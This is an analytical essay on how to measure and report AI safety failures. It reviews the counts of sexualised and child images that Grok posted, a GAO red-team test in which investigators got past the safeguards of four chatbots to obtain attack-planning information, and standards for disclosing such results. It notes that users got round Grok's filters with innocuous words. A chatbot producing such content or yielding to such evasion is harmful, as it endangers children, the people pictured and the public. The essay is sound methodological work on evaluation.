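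Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. Missed images suggest that the true number is higher, but sampling error alone could put it at 19,000, so "at least" is too strong. Vergnolle also relabels CCDH's category as child sexual abuse material, which is a legal category, although CCDH's includes photorealistic pictures of children in swimwear. CCDH's total excludes about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which CCDH counted separately, according to Red Hot Cyber. Including them would have raised the total to about 33,000.

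### Existence, scale and consent

The human reviews establish that Grok posted sexualised images of children. That claim doesn't depend on the sampling or on either classifier's error rates.

The counts also support a claim about scale. The Times ran its models on 525,000 images and they flagged 41%, or about 215,000. Even if half of those flags were wrong, the sample alone would contain more than 100,000 sexualised images of women that @Grok posted in a week. An estimate in the millions requires more assumptions, but two groups reached one using different classifiers and samples. Their totals for all images may be less independent, because the Times got its total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company, and Engadget's remarks about the reliability of such services suggest that CCDH also used one.

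The Times's comparison with other websites is weaker. The Times notes that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak. That number isn't comparable with the Grok count, because it counts videos rather than images and because sexual deepfake videos are a much narrower category than one that can include a woman in a bikini. Grok's reach on X may well have been unprecedented even so, as the experts the Times consulted believe.

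None of the three counts measured consent. Engadget explains that CCDH ignored the users' prompts, so its estimate doesn't separate altered photos of real people from pictures that Grok made from text alone. SpaceDaily notes that CCDH didn't state how many images users had created without consent. But an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

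Bouchaud has some indirect evidence that many were. Of the replies that tagged @Grok, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster. But that figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions, and about a quarter or more of the mentions asked for an image. CCDH could have provided more direct evidence by tracing each sampled image to its prompt and source photo, then reporting how often a user had altered a picture from someone else's account.

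The best evidence on consent came from X and xAI themselves. They told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people pictured, according to the Commissioner's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The Commissioner could therefore find that the companies lacked valid consent without knowing how many images there were.

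### Which safeguard failed

Many of the images in CCDH's 65% may not have been ones xAI's safeguards were meant to stop. The company's usage policy banned sexualising children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". A picture of an adult in a swimsuit counts as sexualised under CCDH's definition but doesn't obviously break the policy. xAI clearly meant to stop sexualised images of children, and every active safeguard failed to stop those that broke the policy.

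Readers can't tell from the counts which of xAI's safeguards was weak. xAI told the Commissioner that it used input filters, output filters and lists of known abuse images, and that "adversarial users" had got around them with innocuous words such as "paint" or "floss". Bouchaud's word cloud of users' requests suggests that many of the images came from plain requests that involved no such trick, since "bikini", "remove" and "clothing" were among the prominent terms. Finding the weak safeguard would require xAI's logs, which should record whether a filter checked each request and with what result.

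CCDH said the 3 million images followed the launch of a new image-editing feature, which readers could easily take to mean that the feature caused them. According to the Commissioner, the "Edit Image" button on X sent users to Grok's website, where the results stayed private unless the user shared or posted them. A count of @Grok's own posts therefore shouldn't include pictures made that way. The button may still have drawn attention to image editing, but Musk's bikini picture also drew attention to it.

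### The January restrictions

CCDH's period ended as the restrictions began, so its count does not cover the time after them. AI Forensics repeated its measurement, and its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of @Grok's images showing minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by January 13 and 14, "suggesting some safeguards were implemented on X".

The filter could plausibly explain the drop, but the users had changed too. According to the Commissioner's report, on January 8 xAI blocked @Grok from answering prompts for sexualised images of identifiable people and limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. Suppose free users had made 90% of the images, and 58% of theirs showed minimal attire, compared with 9% of paying users' images. The overall share would have been 53%, and removing the free users would have lowered it to 9% without any filter.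 The real difference between paying and free users was probably smaller, but a fading trend may also have lowered the share. Sending the same prompts from a paid account before and after January 8 would have separated the filter's effect from the effects of these other changes.

The evidence is more direct for the next round of restrictions, which X announced in mid-January. Conger and colleagues report that Grok afterwards largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in one-piece bathing suits and leotards. The bathing suit images would still count as sexualised under CCDH's definition.

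The result also depends on which Grok product is tested. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of user-generated content in a mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity. That presumably refers to material from Grok's website or app, where AI Forensics had found far more explicit images than on X. A share below 10% and an "overwhelming majority" can both be right for the same week, and some users may have moved from one product to the other.

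In March, X claimed to the Commissioner that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. This is a smaller reduction than the fall of more than 80% in AI Forensics' share, perhaps because most pictures of minimal attire were never violations under X's rules. The Commissioner objected that X hadn't given the original total.

### Replies from the companies and use by regulators

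Neither X nor xAI answered the Times's request for comment, and The Star got no reply from xAI about CCDH's study. Fortune (2026) had earlier received an automated message from xAI that read "Legacy Media Lies". DW reports that X's safety team announced restrictions for all users in mid-January, including geoblocking where such images are illegal. X and xAI disputed none of the counts in these responses. Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok, but this doesn't contradict CCDH's count, because an image can meet CCDH's definition without nudity.

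Governments mostly acted before the large counts existed. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations before the Times published its estimate. The European Commission opened an investigation four days after the estimate. Its statement, as quoted in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), says the risks "seem to have materialised" and cites no count.

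The Canadian Commissioner's June report cites all three counts. It is careful at first, taking no position on the precise volume and concluding only that the images were present, partly because the companies hadn't denied it. But it later cites the "millions of images reported" as demonstrating that the safeguards were insufficient, and it describes CCDH's sexualised images as "deepfakes", although CCDH hadn't established how many showed real people.

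X's own count in that report is far smaller than the estimates of millions. By March 6, X had removed 126 posts that users in Canada had reported and that X had identified as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. This count leaves out everything that nobody in Canada reported, so it doesn't refute the larger estimates. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for Grok's separate website and app. The Commissioner recommended suspending the image generator until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They refused to suspend it, but agreed to annual audits by an independent third party, with statistics on how effective the safeguards are.

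## What to document and how to publish

The F1 of 95% that CCDH reported is consistent with a true share of sexualised images in its Grok sample anywhere between 59% and 72%. If CCDH had published how many images in a human-labelled part of that sample the classifier flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, missed, and correctly left unflagged, readers could have calculated the share and its margin of error themselves.

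A good record lets a stranger recompute the published number without asking the evaluators for anything.

| Item | What to record | What readers can't do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | Name, version, full prompt, threshold, raw scores, dates of use | Try another threshold, or check whether the classifier changed during the study |
| System under test | Product and version, app or developer interface, account type, country, settings, dates | Tell which safeguards were active |
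| Prompts | The full list, where it came from, how the evaluators chose from it, tries per prompt | Tell what kind of use the rate describes |
| Human labels | Labelling guide, who the labellers were, what they could see, each person's original labels | Check that "harmful" has the same meaning as in the headline, or recalculate agreement |
| Errors | Counts in all four cells, and how the evaluators picked the outputs to label | Correct the flag rate |
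| Exclusions | Every output left out, with the reason | Put the refusals or failed requests back in |
| Plan | The preregistration, if there is one, and any departures from it | Tell a prediction from a pattern someone noticed later |
| Code | The scripts that collected, classified and counted the outputs | Find programming errors |
| Funding | Who paid, and who supplied models or staff | Decide which choices to examine most closely |

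Most of the documentation fits in a spreadsheet with one row per output. Each row should include the prompt's number, the time, the output, the classifier's score, each labeller's verdict and the reason for any exclusion. Unlike a summary table, this lets readers work out the rate for a single language or allow for repeated answers to the same prompt.

### Why percentages aren't enough

A sensitivity of 95% could mean the classifier caught 19 of 20 harmful outputs or 1,900 of 2,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100% in the first case and from 94% to 96% in the second.

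Even the four counts can mislead readers who don't know how the evaluators chose the outputs to label. In the earlier example, people read all 200 flagged outputs and found 51 harmful, but they read only 600 of the 9,800 unflagged ones. If one of those 600 is harmful, the raw counts give a sensitivity of 51/52, or 98%. But one in 600 implies about 16 in all 9,800, so the sensitivity is closer to 76%.

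The record should also account for every planned prompt that didn't produce a usable verdict. Suppose a group plans 1,000 prompts. A suspended account stops 40 of them, 25 return an error, and the classifier gives no readable verdict on another 35 answers. It flags 27 of the remaining 900. The flag rate is 3% of the classified answers, but it would be 6.6% of the 935 answers received if all 35 unreadable verdicts should have been flags.

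### What existing standards ask for

The closest model is STARD, a medical checklist for studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard, much as evaluators compare a classifier with human labels. Its 2015 version has 30 items. Researchers have to report the test's threshold and whether they fixed it in advance, say whether the people judging each test knew the result of the other, and draw a diagram of how many patients dropped out at each stage. They also have to publish the counts of true and false positives and negatives, the margins of error and the funding. STARD has no items on prompts, chatbot settings, or what to send a company before publication. STARD-AI, an extension published in 2025, covers tests that use AI, but only for medical diagnosis.

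In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the evaluation's purpose, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, including their uncertainty. It therefore covers the settings of the system under test better than STARD does. But a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with automatic scoring, so the guidance is poorly suited to studies that sample what users have posted, as the Grok counts did.

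*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems, and rules of conduct for those who look for them. Companies would run disclosure programmes and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A shared body would pass reports on to other developers whose systems may have the same flaw. The proposal is modelled on software security, where a single reproducible example is usually enough to show that a flaw exists. A completed form can therefore support a claim that a flaw exists, but it doesn't supply the counts needed to calculate an error rate.

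An evaluator who wants to publish a rate would do best to start from STARD, because what it omits is easy to add from the table above. A flaw report suits someone with one alarming output better than STARD's 30-item checklist.

### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI and Google both compete with xAI, and each of the three counts of Grok's images seems to have relied on a model from one of them. Nothing suggests that either company influenced the results. But a competitor's classifier can be unintentionally unfair, because its developer trained it to apply a particular policy, perhaps partly on answers in the style of the developer's own chatbot.

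Naming the classifier's developer alerts readers to a possible conflict of interest but doesn't correct the reported number. Blind human labels make a correction possible because they show how often the classifier wrongly flags a rival's outputs. A competitor's classifier checked against 500 such labels is better evidence than an unchecked classifier from a neutral developer.

Evaluators who can't afford many labels can run both companies' classifiers on both products. Suppose company A's classifier flags 2% of A's answers and 5% of company B's, while B's classifier flags 4% of A's and 2% of B's. Each classifier makes its own company's product look safer, so evaluators can't rank the products from these results. If both classifiers flagged more of B's answers, A's commercial interest would be unlikely to explain the difference, though both classifiers could still be making the same mistake.

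A study should also disclose less obvious interests. A firm that sells filters benefits when popular chatbots look unsafe, and a campaign group may raise more money after an alarming report. The company under test benefits when its system looks safe, and it may also choose the outside analyst, as Twitter did with Sprinklr. These interests don't make a result wrong, and often nobody without an interest would pay for the study. The disclosure should cover money, free access to models, the labellers' employers, and any right a funder has to see the results early or delay their publication.

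### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

An organisation can claim more than its evidence supports even when it has no obvious stake in the result. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about the electrical grid. The requests triggered safeguards on all four, but the investigators got round them, and in under 12 hours each chatbot had produced information that could help someone plan an attack. The investigators checked this information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

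This is good evidence that each chatbot can help plan an attack, but almost no evidence of how often it would. The investigators ran the experiment only once per chatbot, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic, which makes Claude, that the tests captured one point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and couldn't support comparisons between the chatbots.

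According to the report, GAO was able to "circumvent" the safeguards. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, was blunter, saying that "in this case, those safeguards didn't work" (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). Both descriptions are fair if readers see the whole sentence. "Circumvent" makes clear that the safeguards reacted and that someone then worked to get past them. Without "in this case", Walsh's version could suggest that the chatbots simply answered.

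Walsh also described a discussion with one company about more than 300 of the prompts. The company said that about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections to something safer. It was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). OpenAI said that three responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the safeguards failed on 0.9% of responses by OpenAI's own count, but the investigators still got what they wanted. A company could truthfully advertise the other 99% even though the only recorded attempt succeeded, so readers need both the failure rate per response and the outcome of the attempt.

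GAO's phrase "largely viable" fits the evidence much better than "verified, feasible attacks", which is how the "Fast Facts" on the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describe the result. The main summary refers instead to "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". FedScoop reports that experts confirmed important parts, including that the explosives would detonate. But IBTimes UK lists several errors in the chatbots' answers, such as inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match any scheduled event. The investigators also left some instructions untested and changed some of their checks for safety reasons.

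It also matters who wrote the plans. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled them from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience, but GAO's conclusion refers to "the plans generated by AI". OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from everyone else's. GAO replied by pointing to its methodology and noting that ChatGPT had eventually provided usable information. That reply supports the existence claim, but it doesn't justify describing whole plans as the work of a chatbot.

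The weakest claim is about speed. GAO writes in the "Fast Facts" that the information wasn't new but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The investigators measured the hours, but no group in the study did the same task with a search engine, so the test doesn't support the "weeks or months" part. When Anthropic raised the missing baseline, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK.

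Hassan went further still, saying that a terrorist could get a "concrete playbook for how to carry out a deadly attack" in less than 12 hours. GAO had cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators were not typical users. Retellings also introduce factual errors. FedScoop reports that both plans against the grid used the same method, but GAO lists a different one for each.

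A sentence that states only what the evidence supports isn't much longer than the headlines: "In one test of each of four chatbots in spring 2026, government investigators got past the safeguards within 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack." Evaluators should write such a sentence before the press release, then check every summary, caption and interview answer against it. Interview answers are the hardest to control, so the person being interviewed should have the sentence at hand.

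### Outputs too dangerous or unlawful to publish

GAO withheld its prompts, its techniques and the name of the chatbot behind each result. It was clearly right to withhold the prompts and techniques. Withholding the names prevented readers from ranking the chatbots on a test that couldn't support a ranking, but it also prevented them from comparing each company's reply with its result.

Some of the lost detail can be published safely. A table could address OpenAI's objection about who contributed what by listing each element of a plan (location, timing, materials) and marking whether it came from the chatbot, the investigator or an outside source. The table needn't name the actual location or materials.

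A group that finds dangerous text can publish the counts, the labels and a general description of each output, and keep the full set on a secure computer. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the set, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters a single character. Reviewers who later see the files can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited them since publication. The hash doesn't prove that the outputs were genuine, but the company's logs can if the group records the account and time of each conversation.

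Reviewers should have relevant expertise, no stake in the result, and a written agreement that lets them publish their conclusion even if unfavourable. They should also choose which outputs to read, because the group would probably pick its most convincing examples. If a reviewer draws 60 outputs at random from those labelled harmful and agrees with every label, probably no more than about 5% of such labels are wrong.

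Evaluators can't lawfully keep sexualised images of children for reviewers to inspect, so they should get legal advice before starting any study likely to produce or find such images. They should report any they find to a body authorised to handle them, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. They can then cite that body's confirmation to support the published count.

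Private material also needs protection. Reprinting altered photographs in a study can harm the people in them a second time, and blurring their faces may not protect them if the original post is still online.

### The company's right of reply

Before publishing, evaluators should send the company the exact claim they intend to make, their definition of harm, the counts, and details of which product version and account they tested and when. They should also send the outputs behind any example, using a secure channel for dangerous ones. If they only ask for comment on "our findings about your safeguards", the company has nothing specific to check and tends to reply with a general statement about its commitment to safety.

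Anthropic's letter to GAO is a reasonable example of what a company needs. In it, the company asked for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results" and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Evaluators should hold back any fresh prompts meant for a later confirmatory test.

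Evaluators have to decide separately how long a company gets to respond and how long it gets to fix the problem. One or two weeks is usually enough to check a rate for factual errors. Fixes take longer. In software security, Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw, and the CERT Coordination Center allows 45. A similar delay makes sense for a working method of getting dangerous instructions from an AI system, because publishing it would help attackers, but it makes little sense for something like the Grok images, which anyone on X could already see.

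The deadline for the company's reply should be set in advance, and the company shouldn't have a veto. Evaluators can handle most replies by sorting them into corrections, context and promises. If a company corrects an error, such as the wrong model version, the text should change. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, offered context when it told GAO that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that the paid US accounts in the test counted as lower risk than free or foreign ones. If that is right, the result may not apply to a free account in another country, and the published claim should name the account type. All four companies said their products had improved since the test. A report should attribute such statements to the company rather than present them as findings.

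As with the ten-chatbot test, a fix affects only present-tense claims. By the time GAO released its report in November, about seven months had passed, and OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Writing that ChatGPT "gives" such answers would therefore require a new test.

OpenAI itself replayed the requests behind the 325 responses on the newer model, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK. Nobody outside the company had verified this. Even if it is accurate, people had written those requests for the older model, and someone refused by the newer one would try something else. The replay is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI has blocked the old approach. To show that the newer model is harder to misuse, outside testers would have to spend a similar amount of time on it and adapt their requests as they went.

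Safeguards that act late also need to be described carefully. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Outsiders can't determine this, so it is worth asking the company, which can probably tell from its logs.

### What the law requires

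The main legal duties to publish or support accuracy figures fall on companies. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, such as social networks, to report at least yearly on their content moderation. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small firms are mostly exempt. The largest platforms must report every six months and, under Article 42, break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Article 15 doesn't specify which error rate to give, so a platform could report high overall accuracy without revealing how many harmful posts its filter misses. The Act's coverage of standalone chatbots is also less clear than its coverage of social networks like X.

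In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to a classifier in 2025, after the company Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing, because its model had been trained mainly on academic writing. The final order bars Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence. The same principle would apply to a chatbot company that advertised a filter as blocking 99% of harmful requests.

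Neither rule requires a university or a campaign group to publish its classifier's error rates. But if a firm tests rivals' products to promote its own, its report may count as advertising. The FTC could then ask the firm for its evidence, and the rivals could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising.

Outside researchers must obey the laws on defamation, privacy and illegal images, and companies may also enforce their terms of service. A company can attack a study without disputing its numbers, as X did when it sued CCDH. X claimed that CCDH had broken its terms by scraping tweets and had gained unauthorised access to data held by an analytics firm, but it didn't sue for defamation. In March 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the case and concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. X appealed, so anyone relying on the ruling should first check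 the outcome of the appeal.

European researchers have a firmer legal basis for collecting posts. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studies of systemic risks in the EU. To qualify, they must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding, which is good practice even where the law doesn't require it.
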